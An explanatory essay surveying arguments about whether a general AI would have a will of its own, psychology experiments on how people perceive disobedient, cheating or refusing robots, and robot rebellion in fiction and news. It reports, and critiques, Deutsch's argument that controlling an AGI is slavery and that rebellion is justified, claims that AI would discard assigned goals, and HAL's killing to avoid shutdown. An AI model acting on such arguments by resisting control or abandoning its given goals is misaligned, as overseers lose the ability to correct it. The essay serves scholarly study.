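Deutsch argues that an AGI would be a person. He uses "people" for anything that can create explanations, whether it has a brain or a processor, and he compares making an AGI to raising a child. In his view, building one that "cannot help playing chess" would be as immoral as raising a child who could not choose his own path in life. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points of a talk by Deutsch, including this one: "Trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery." Deutsch also told Naval that an AGI should own the computer it runs on, since a mind that doesn't own its body is a slave.

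Slaves are entitled to rebel, and Deutsch expects that sooner or later some enslaved AGIs would. To prevent this, he would give AGIs full human rights and membership of the same culture as everyone else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worried that society could not hold robots to their promises, because software that can copy itself has little to fear from punishment. Deutsch replies that copies need hardware, which costs money, so a court could fine a criminal AGI much as it fines a criminal person. He also thinks most people keep their promises for better reasons than fear of punishment.

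On this view, trying to keep an AGI under control is itself dangerous, which is close to the reverse of what most people who work on AI safety believe. The view relies on the assumption that a mind raised among decent people will usually turn out decent. This is roughly true of children, but they are born with dispositions, such as attachment to their caregivers, that a program might not have.

Deutsch's moral argument also gives no reason to loosen control over a system that isn't a person. He writes that giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "may be weird" but does Siri no harm, because a present-day AI is not a stunted AGI. To apply the argument, developers would have to know which kind of system they had, but he has already said that they can't test for this in the ordinary way.

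### Totschnig on goals that change with understanding

Totschnig also thinks a general AI could abandon the goal its makers gave it, but he reaches this conclusion by examining what a goal is. He argues that writers who say an agent would never replace its final goal treat what the agent wants as entirely separate from what it knows, when the two are connected.

One version of the argument concerns the meaning of instructions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to make paper clips and converts the whole universe into them. Totschnig, following another philosopher, Steve Petersen, asks whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip when no paper is left and nobody is alive to use it. A machine that decided it didn't would stop long before it had converted the whole universe. More precise wording would not settle such questions permanently, because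 even the definition of a metre uses terms like "vacuum" and "second", which depend on theories that could prove mistaken. Someone who received an order today about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would have to give up or guess what its writer would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

Totschnig counts this kind of reinterpretation as full autonomy. That seems too generous, because the person with the phlogiston order is still trying to carry it out. A machine that did the same could produce results nobody expected and still be perfectly obedient as far as it could tell.

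The other connection, which Totschnig considers decisive, is through validity. He argues that a goal has force only because of some value it serves, and that a system with a general understanding of the world would understand this and adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He considers the main philosophical theories of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual will) and expects a general AI to change its original goal under any of them. He then says "we can be sure" it will not pursue just any goal we give it, which is a much stronger claim than the possibility he set out to defend. He calls the result good news and bad news, because we need not fear a paper-clip machine but can't hope for a controllable superhuman servant either.

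But it is possible to understand a value without acting on it. A historian can explain why gentlemen once fought duels over honour without ever fighting one. Similarly, a machine might understand that people see no point in its goal and still pursue it. Totschnig has to show that this understanding would change what the machine does, and his account of what goals are doesn't show that.

Dennis finds it hard to picture something both superintelligent and that rigid, but she isn't convinced that this proves it can't exist. She also questions whether a machine would have to find its values for itself. Researchers have designed an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target by applying a coded version of the laws of war. She suggests that a machine might be fully autonomous and still friendly if designers could specify human values accurately and build them in. She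 doesn't claim that anyone knows how to do this.

Segerdahl (2022), in an ethics blog post about Totschnig's paper, writes that each side seems to accuse the other of projecting the wrong self-image onto future AI, either that of a present-day machine or that of a human being. He asks whether it makes sense to look for the right image to project at all.

### Arguments that machines can never have a will

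Deutsch and Totschnig both think a machine could have goals of its own. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, agree that general intelligence requires such goals but deny that any algorithm can have them. They argue that a general AI would have to set and refine its own goals, and that to do so it would have to be capable of wanting something.

Roli and colleagues trace wanting to the way living things are organised. A cell constantly rebuilds itself, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and it dies if it stops. Some things are therefore good for it and others bad, and it acts accordingly. They say that even bacteria choose in this minimal sense, which requires neither consciousness nor a nervous system. A program, they argue, only turns inputs into outputs and needs nothing, so "algorithms cannot want anything".

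The rest of their argument is about improvisation. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also be a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and knowing that it works as a paperweight doesn't let anyone deduce that it can crack coconuts. A program works with the categories its makers gave it, so it can't discover a use that those categories don't already imply. An organism can discover such uses because it looks at the engine block with its needs in mind.

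Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, repeats the point that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, agrees that a self-manufacturing body is important but is less sure that machines will never have one. He argues that researchers who want full autonomy and generality may have to build something like an organism, and that it "will have a will of its own". Trying to automate everything could then end in a loss of control.

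Critics can dispute either half of Roli and colleagues' argument. They claim that nothing a program does comes from its own internal history. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong forum discussion, answers that a language model has gigabytes of such history in the numerical weights it acquired in training. The link between improvising and having needs is also weak. A chatbot can suggest a dozen odd uses for an engine block without needing any of them, and a bacterium has urgent needs but can improvise very little. Roli and colleagues would say that the chatbot is only recombining what people have written, but they would still have to explain why only something that needs a new use for an object could come up with one.

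Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that machines "will never have a will, or consciousness", because computers can only run models and, in their view, nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as the human mind. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, conclude from the same premise that AGI is impossible. Both claims follow from the premise about models, and neither follows from the other, so even if Landgrebe and Smith are right, they haven't shown that general intelligence requires a will.

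Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain part of the premise with a gamble. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like growth of 5% a round. But someone who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Over many rounds a typical player's money shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949), while a few very lucky players keep the average up. The average across players says little about what will happen to any one of them. A process like this is called non-ergodic, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic too, in a far less tidy way. A machine that learns from past data therefore has no guarantee of coping with what comes next.

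People have no such guarantee either, and they still count as generally intelligent. Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, which is much weaker than showing that it is impossible in principle. Deutsch is on Rapaport's side. A principle named after Deutsch holds that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions for the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved.

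### Choosing means and choosing ends

The main rival to all these views is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal" (quoted in Totschnig). On this account, intelligence is skill in choosing the means to a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also describes intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour "conducive to reaching goals", much as Legg and Hutter do. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) takes nearly the opposite view to Deutsch, describing AGI as "work on command".

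Totschnig concedes that today's machines seem to fit the thesis. Engineers normally program a self-driving car to travel safely, but they could program the same car to knock over stop signs. He thinks this is possible only because the car understands nothing except traffic.

The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent machine could have a strange goal, or a servile one. Whether the machine would keep that goal for ever is a separate question, and the thesis is compatible with a machine that rebels. Deutsch makes the stronger claim that a general intelligence *must* be able to disobey, so he has to rule out even the possibility of a machine that can think about anything, including its own orders, and always carries them out. A defender of the orthogonality thesis only has to show that such a machine is possible. That still needs an argument, because the machine would have to be able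 to examine every belief it held about its goal without any of its conclusions changing what it pursued.

The philosophers Vincent Müller (who also wrote the encyclopedia entry) and Michael Cannon think that people who warn of catastrophe have avoided this difficulty by using "intelligence" in two senses. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) divides the standard argument into two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, which Müller and Cannon think requires general intelligence of the human kind, including the ability to reflect on one's goals. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which they find plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a fixed goal. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, they can't be combined to support the conclusion. Müller and Cannon accept that purely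 instrumental AI could do great damage through bad design or bad use.

One reply is that the argument can use the instrumental sense throughout. A machine far better than people at finding means to ends, across every kind of problem, might be able to outmanoeuvre them even if it never questioned its own ends. Müller and Cannon must then show that a machine cannot become that skilled unless it can also question its ends.

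The other reply accepts that the machine could reflect on its goals but denies that this would make much difference. The machine would need a criterion for deciding whether a goal is worth keeping, and the criterion it already has is the goal itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström has defended the standard argument against Müller and Cannon. Totschnig would say that the machine could find a better criterion by understanding where values come from, so the disagreement again depends on whether understanding a value is enough to make a machine act on it.

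### Mathematical proofs as evidence about fixed objectives

In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Few objectives are as fixed and testable as proving a conjecture, because a proof can be checked step by step. These results are therefore relevant to the claim that a program must be free to choose its own objectives before it can create new knowledge.

Mathematical discoveries by computers are most awkward for Roli and colleagues, who use mathematics as an example of what algorithms can't do. They cite Andrew Wiles's description of proving Fermat's last theorem, in which he stumbled around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch, and conclude that the insight "is not algorithmic". Computers running algorithms have now made similar discoveries. Roli and colleagues could say that the computers did so without insight, but then insight isn't necessary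 for mathematical discovery.

Landgrebe and Smith's position is easier to defend. They attribute much of AI's success on standard tests to contamination, meaning that the answers were already in the training data. Contamination can't explain a proof that nobody had found before. But their thesis is about open-ended environments such as conversation and social life, so they can say that mathematics was always an easier case because its rules are explicit.

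Deutsch's views give reasons both for and against treating a machine's solution to a famous open problem as evidence of general intelligence. He wrote that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at "overcoming unforeseen difficulties", and solving such a problem consists almost entirely of overcoming them. He also can't easily dismiss proofs as mere calculation, because he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology. But solving an assigned problem doesn't show that the machine could have turned it down and worked on something more interesting, which is what he means by disobedience.

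He could answer that the machines weren't thinking, because they didn't choose their objectives. That would protect his second step by making it true by definition. He could still say that an obedient machine is not an AGI, but he could no longer use its obedience to predict which problems it will fail to solve.

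## Why people see a mind in a machine that does not do as it is told

People more often come to suspect that a machine has a will when it malfunctions, such as when a printer jams before a deadline, than by reading Deutsch or Totschnig. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey in which 79% of people scolded their computers for not doing what they wanted and 73% cursed at them.

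Mind attribution means judging that a thing has intentions, beliefs, desires, free will or consciousness. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), the same person may see a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another. Experiments suggest that people see slightly more mind in a machine that is unpredictable or cheats at a game. They also suggest that people see less mind in a machine that deliberately hurts somebody than in one that helps. The effect of refusal is mostly unknown, because experimenters have usually asked people how satisfied they were rather than whether they saw a mind in the machine.

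### The need to explain and control

Waytz and colleagues propose that people see a mind in a machine that behaves unexpectedly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. When a machine does something unexpected, its owner wants to know why it did that and what it will do next. Few owners can answer by thinking about code or circuits, but they are all used to explaining what people do by what they want and believe, so they explain the machine in the same way. "It doesn't want to print" is a poor explanation of why a printer fails, but it comes to mind quickly and makes the failure feel less random.

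If this is right, people should see more mind in unpredictable machines, and in any machine whose behaviour they have a strong reason to predict. In the first study, 49 students marked on a line how often their computer went wrong and how far it seemed to have a mind of its own. The correlation between the two answers was 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Another 63 students rated whether their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires, and the correlation between this and how often it went wrong was 0.34. But students who know little about computers may have more trouble with them and also be more inclined to talk about them as if they were people, so the faults may not be the cause.

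To test whether unpredictability leads people to see a mind in a machine, Waytz and colleagues gave 32 people descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Some participants read a predictable version, in which the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read an unpredictable version, in which Clocky would do one or the other and the owner had no say. Each participant read predictable descriptions of 15 gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the other 15, and rated every gadget from 1 to 7 for having a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

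In a follow-up survey, 62% of respondents said that predictable movement was more typical of a human than random movement. This counts against the objection that people may see a mind in random movement simply because it reminds them of other people.

In another study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum asked ten yes-or-no questions of what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers came in random order. People who got five of each answer rated Asimo's mind at 1.87 out of 5, compared with 1.57 for those who got mostly "yes" and 1.26 for those who got mostly "no". The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant on its own.

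The researchers also showed 63 people the same videos of a household robot, each ending before the robot finished what it was doing. They asked some viewers to guess what came next and paid them a dollar per correct answer. This group rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, against 1.65 for those who only watched. Everyone saw the same robot, so the difference must have come from the viewers. But the paid group also rated the robot somewhat higher on ordinary qualities such as usefulness and strength, and the analysis didn't show that the increase was specific to ratings of its mind.

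People may say a machine has "a mind of its own" without meaning it, so Waytz and colleagues put 23 volunteers in a brain scanner and asked them to rate how much each gadget had a mind of its own. Unpredictable gadgets scored 2.73 out of 5 and predictable ones 1.58. Only one brain region was significantly more active for the unpredictable gadgets, a part of the lower prefrontal cortex that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. This suggests that the phrase is more than a figure of speech, but it isn't conclusive, because the same region also responds to rewards and to mistaken predictions. The volunteers had also just memorised which gadgets were unpredictable, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

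In the last study, 42 people felt that they understood and could predict things slightly better after describing them in human terms, but nobody checked whether their predictions were more accurate.

These results have two limits. First, except in the scanner study, the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 out of 7, so most people thought they had little or no mind, though slightly more than the other gadgets. Second, the machines that seemed to have more of a will did not reliably seem better at their jobs. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34 against 4.11), a drop more than twice as large as the rise in apparent will. Asimo's efficiency ratings did not differ significantly, and the paid group rated their robot as more efficient, by a margin just short of significance.

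The machines in these experiments weren't really disobedient either, since Asimo answered every question and Clocky did what its designers intended. For chatbots, unpredictability might even have the opposite effect. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) investigates whether showing people several different answers to one prompt could make them see the system as less human. This is plausible, because different answers shown together look more like the result of chance than of changing moods.

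### Robots that hurt people

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) found that people see less mind in a care robot that attacks its patient. On the account above, they should see a great deal of mind in it, because such an attack is extremely unexpected.

Swiderska and Küster tested two theories about how people see wrongdoers. According to moral typecasting theory, people divide any moral event into someone who acts and someone who suffers, and credit the one who acts with the ability to plan, whether the act is good or bad. According to dehumanisation theory, people deny human qualities to those who do harm, so a violent robot should seem to have less of a mind.

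All three experiments showed or described an elderly man who stumbles near a robot. Participants then rated the robot's experience (whether it could feel things such as fear, hunger and pleasure), its agency (whether it could plan, remember, communicate and tell right from wrong) and its consciousness. In the table, p is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the one reported if the robot's behaviour had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

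| Experiment | What the robot did | Experience | Agency | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 125 people | Attacked the man, or failed to support him | Not significant (p = .39) | Lower for the attacker (p = .01) | Lower for the attacker (p = .03) |
| Images, 112 people | Attacked with a club, reached out to help, or did nothing | Lower for the attacker than for the helper (p = .05) | Not significant (p = .26) | Not significant (p = .35) |
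| Animations, 129 people | Kicked the man, or ran to help him | Lower for the attacker (p = .01) | Lower for the attacker (p < .001) | Lower for the attacker (p < .001) |

In the animations a human sometimes took the robot's place, and the human attacker lost apparent mind in much the same way.

Swiderska and Küster conclude that harmful robots seem to have less mind than benevolent and neutral ones. The evidence for the comparison with neutral robots is weaker. Only the image experiment included a robot that did nothing, and it scored 2.42 for experience, slightly below the attacker's 2.67, while the helper scored 3.39. The helper may have scored higher than the attacker because kindness increased apparent mind, not because violence reduced it. The helper's face may also have looked frightened for the falling man, making it seem more capable of feeling.

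People did see the attacks as more deliberate. In the image experiment, they rated the attack 5.89 out of 7 for how intentional it was, compared with 4.71 for helping and 4.92 for doing nothing, and the animations gave a similar result. In the text experiment the difference was not significant, and people thought neither act was very intentional. So people can believe that a robot meant to kick an old man and still give it a low score for agency, perhaps because that score includes understanding others and knowing right from wrong. They judge humans in a similar way when they call a violent man a mindless thug. If having a will means acting on purpose, a robot that does harm may well seem to have more of a will, even though it seems to have less of a mind in other ways.

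### Robots that cheat

Cheating has a more consistent effect. Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that played fairly, falsely announced that it had won, or changed its hand gesture to win. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that players saw more agency in the cheating robots, and most in the one that changed its gesture. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) had a robot cheat to win, lose or tie, and players were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. A robot that cheats to lose is at least as surprising and breaks the same rule, so neither surprise nor rule-breaking can be the whole explanation, and the obvious motive for cheating to win may also matter.

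Yasuda and colleagues tested whether other bad behaviour would have the same effect as cheating. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. Twice mid-game, after losing a round, the robot changed its gesture to win, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or just stretched its hand. Players reacted strongly to the cheating, swearing and insults, though the swearing and insults mostly amused them.

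Coders who did not know which robot each player had faced read the players' written descriptions. Only the cheating robot came across as an agent, or as having beliefs, intentions or desires, significantly more often than the robot that stretched. One player complained of its "smug attitude". The swearing and insulting robots fell in between and did not differ significantly from the cheating robot. Brian Scassellati of Yale co-authored all these cheating studies, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful.

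A robot can also seem to have more agency without breaking any rules. In *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, Gary (2014) showed 80 adults a video of a humanoid robot working with a person on a shared task. She told half of them that the robot produced its own behaviour and half that somebody was controlling it remotely. The first group credited it with significantly more agency. In a further study of 240 adults, it was the robot's speech that affected how much agency they saw in it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) likewise predicts that people will see more of a mind in an AI if they think of it as autonomous. An experiment on disobedience therefore needs to compare the disobedient robot with an obedient one that seems equally autonomous, or it may only be measuring the effect of autonomy.

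### Protests and refusals

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) retells an old joke about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer and waits twenty minutes. Willie explains that it intended to bring one but decided to do something else. This is an excuse that someone free to choose might give, but the owner sends Willie back to the manufacturer as a faulty appliance.

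In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) asked 27 students to have a robot knock down three towers of cans, one of which another robot had just finished with a show of pride. When ordered to destroy that tower, the robot objected that the other robot had "worked really hard on it". If the student insisted, it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. It gave in at the fourth order. Twenty of the 27 students had the tower knocked down.

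The students who spared the tower did not credit the robot with significantly more agency than those who destroyed it, and it made no significant difference whether the robot looked human or ran on wheels. But every robot in the experiment protested, so the results can't show whether protest makes a machine seem to have more of a mind.

When asked what the robot was "supposed to" do, about half the students said that its makers had designed or programmed it to obey. Six thought it could have done otherwise but ought to have obeyed. One student gave up because they doubted that the robot would ever knock the tower down, and also rated its agency low. Waytz and colleagues would expect this low rating, since a machine that always refuses is predictable. A chatbot that refuses every request for bomb-making instructions is predictable in the same way. One student is very little evidence, but the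 idea would be easy to test by comparing a chatbot that always refuses with one that occasionally refuses for no obvious reason.

More recent experiments on refusal have had other aims. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, read about robots that received unsafe commands. Some robots complied, some refused out of concern that a person might get hurt, and some refused and proposed a safer alternative. Participants thought the robots that proposed an alternative were the safest and those that expressed concern were the most empathetic. Perceived empathy was the experiment's closest measure of perceived mind, and it depended on how the robot worded its refusal.

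Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people judge a chatbot's replies to requests that might have been harmful. People preferred full compliance, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. Among the alternatives, they liked a vague, partial answer best, and it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The researchers asked about helpfulness, frustration and ethics, among other things, but not about whether the chatbot seemed to have intentions.

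In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a chatbot's replies to 18 factual questions. The chatbot refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

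That chatbot said only that it was unable to answer, which is not defiance. To learn whether defiance makes a chatbot seem to have a will, researchers would have to compare people's reactions to "I can't" and "I could, but I won't", and ask them about the chatbot's intentions as well as how satisfied they were.

### Whether disobedience makes a machine look intelligent

Slavkovik and colleagues write that a machine that always does what it is asked is "of limited autonomy and intelligence". They have a point, since sensible refusal takes judgement, as Mirsky's guide robot illustrates. But people who watch a machine refuse may just think it is broken.

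The closest test is *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), which showed people videos of the board game Battleship and analysed the answers of 179 viewers. Each viewer saw either a human or a robot play once honestly and once dishonestly. When cheating, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Viewers rated the robot's intelligence at 4.95 out of 7 when it was honest and 5.22 when it cheated. The human's rating fell from 4.68 to 4.48.

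Overall, cheating had no significant effect on perceived intelligence (p = .73). Its effect differed significantly between the robot and the human (p = .01), but Ullman and colleagues don't report whether the rise in the robot's rating was significant. They suggest that viewers found cheating novel and surprising in a robot. Cheating also takes some skill, because the robot has to recognise a hit and see that moving the ship would avoid it. So even if the rating had clearly risen, viewers might have been crediting the robot with cunning, which it could also show by playing skilfully within the rules.

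The other results give the idea little support. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, Yasuda and colleagues found that the cheating robot did not seem significantly more knowledgeable than the one that stretched its hand. The insulting robot did, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049). It may have sounded like an expert because it criticised its opponent's game.

Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot on twelve qualities, including "competent" and "intelligent", and whether they would use it again. The average rating did not differ significantly between the chatbots that refused and the one that never refused (p = .70). People's answers on all the items were closely related, which makes it less likely that the chatbots that refused seemed more intelligent but less likable, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. Participants who strongly disliked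 uncertainty gave the refusing chatbots lower ratings.

Seeing a mind in a chatbot and thinking it competent also seem to be partly separate judgements. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports on 115 people who had more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots. The warmer or more competent a chatbot seemed, the more they trusted it and the more useful they found it, but of the two, only warmth predicted how human it seemed.

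None of these experiments shows that disobedience in itself makes a machine seem more intelligent. Many people believe that a truly intelligent machine would rebel, but they probably don't get this belief from watching machines misbehave.

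## Robot rebellion in fiction and in news coverage of AI

Nearly everyone has heard of a film in which a machine rebels. Writers have told stories about intelligent machines that revolt for about 150 years, and many people think of these stories when they imagine AI going badly. News coverage links intelligence to revolt less often than its critics suggest, although some headlines describe a malfunction as if the machine had rebelled. There is less evidence that fiction or news coverage changes what people believe about AI.

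### Why clever machines rebel in stories

Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, finds the plot as early as 1872, in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. A philosopher in the novel suggests that machines may evolve consciousness and enslave people, so the people destroy their machines. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", written about twenty years later, an automatic chess player loses a game and strangles its inventor.

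Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers, who eventually kill every human being except one. The robots are capable from the start, but for years they want nothing. They rebel after one of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like people. The rebellion comes from the will this gives them rather than from an increase in intelligence.

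Later films often leave out that step. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that a military computer network, Skynet, became intelligent and then decided to exterminate humanity. Anyone who learned about AI from this film would expect a sufficiently clever machine to turn on people without further cause.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. HAL disobeys the crew to protect a mission that people gave it, much as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. Audiences probably remember HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors better than its reason for refusing.

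Scholars have tried to explain why stories of robot rebellion appeal to people. In *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal reads *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels alongside the history of slave revolts. She points out that people who lived in ease did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Giving that work to a machine raises no such ethical problem if the machine supplies only muscle power, but it might if the machine has mental faculties, and the machine could then be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) takes up the same theme through "Clear", a 1983 techno-funk track from Detroit in which machines revolt and erase the human past.

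In his 2017 essay *Intelligence: a history*, the philosopher Stephen Cave describes how the belief that the more intelligent are entitled to rule began in Greek philosophy and was later used to defend slavery and colonialism. People who have absorbed this belief will naturally expect a machine cleverer than they are to take over.

If machines rebel because people mistreat them, even a very intelligent machine should cause no trouble when treated well, whereas good treatment won't help if intelligence brings a claim to rule. But these are both explanations of stories, and neither gives a reason to think that a more capable machine will in fact acquire a will. Dihal's argument, like Deutsch's claim that controlling an AGI would be slavery, applies only to machines with minds that can be wronged, and Cave describes a belief about intelligence that he thinks people should question.

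### Asimov's objection, and machines that harm by obeying

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he explained that he thought of robots as manufactured objects and assumed that engineers would give them safety features, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters. This view led to his Laws of Robotics, from the early 1940s. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first.

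Ascher quotes another writer's view that the Laws greatly strengthened the idea of the robot as a "nonrebelling servant". This is only partly accurate, because the second law obliges a robot to disobey anyone who tells it to hurt somebody. Asimov's robots refuse such orders to prevent harm, as a guide dog does when it won't step in front of a car. In "The Pacifist", which Ascher also describes, a designer builds a military computer that does pure mathematics willingly but answers military problems with insults. The generals would call that insubordination, but the computer is doing what its designer intended.

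Ascher thought that by 1962 machines that dominate people were no longer a major theme in stories about computers, though she allowed that the natural successors of those machines might be in stories about robots, which she wasn't examining. In several of the stories she found, the machine causes trouble by doing as it is told. In one, a computer that schedules a railway creates chaos because the programmers left out a small detail. In "Dumb Waiter", a city's inhabitants return three years after a wartime evacuation, and the system that runs the city's routine tasks gets in their way.

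"Sam Hall" is the clearest counterexample to Skynet. A totalitarian government uses a computer to stay in power, and the computer obeys. The rebel is the chief programmer, who enters false records that blame revolutionary acts on a man who doesn't exist. Obedient machines in fiction are far older than computers. According to Resenha Crítica's review of *AI Narratives*, edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, E. R. Truitt finds that medieval writers imagined artificial servants that spy, police borders and act as slaves "in the service of power".

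Ascher also quotes a newspaper editorial that reassured nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug", and Gyges offered similar reassurance in 2026. Pulling the plug is a reasonable answer to Skynet, at least if people act in time, but in "Sam Hall" the people who could unplug the machine want it running.

### How often news articles describe AI as an agent

News stories could spread the rebellion plot less directly, by routinely describing AI as something that acts for itself. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used software to label the roles that words play in 49,120 sentences about AI. For example, AI is an instrument in "she used AI to write a poem" and a creator in "AI wrote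 a poem".

AI was presented as acting intentionally in about 1.1% of its roles before ChatGPT's release and 1.2% after it, which is not a significant difference (p = .64). The count rose from 45 to 340, but there were also more than six times as many articles. In both periods, AI was presented as an instrument at least six times as often as it was presented as acting intentionally.

The number of sentences in which AI thinks, believes or speaks rose from 190 to 1,011 after ChatGPT, but their share of the total fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from one type of celebrity story, about what AI "thinks" a famous person will look like at 70. A regular reader of general news would still have seen more human-like descriptions of AI afterwards, because there was much more coverage of AI.

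The tone of coverage became more alarmed, but articles were not noticeably more likely to treat AI as an agent. Ryazanov and colleagues took 200 sentences with danger-related language from each period and had two people code them separately. One coder judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses such as fraud, which require a dishonest person and an AI that does what that person wants. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% or 30.5% depending on the coder. The share of articles mentioning AGI held steady at about 1.9%.

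For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) searched 18,032 English-language articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, and found 1,631 that were mainly about language models. They then hand-coded 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject. The coders agreed fairly well, scoring 0.76 and 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

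Of the articles about language models, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% credited it with something like thought, and none attributed feelings to it. The amount of mental language varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. Some of this language was hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". Explicit denials that a model was an agent made up about 6% of the coded sentences.

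The two studies seem to disagree about how common agency is because they counted different things. Ryazanov and colleagues looked at every role AI played in sentences about any kind of AI, while Nguyen and Wischnewski checked whether an article about chatbots contained any agentic language, so one sentence may be enough to count. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which covers only language models in health, also found little human-like description in the news. TikTok and Reddit had more extreme examples, including a man who "fell in love with and married his AI bot".

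None of these figures measures how often news coverage depicts rebellion. Both "ChatGPT writes essays" and "ChatGPT defies its creators" present ChatGPT as an agent, but only the second resembles *R.U.R.* The closest evidence is about the fear of losing control. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found that this fear was growing alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. Measuring how often journalists use the rebellion plot would require counting words like "rogue" and "defies", and pictures of the Terminator, in a representative sample.

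### "Rogue" agents in the headlines of 2026

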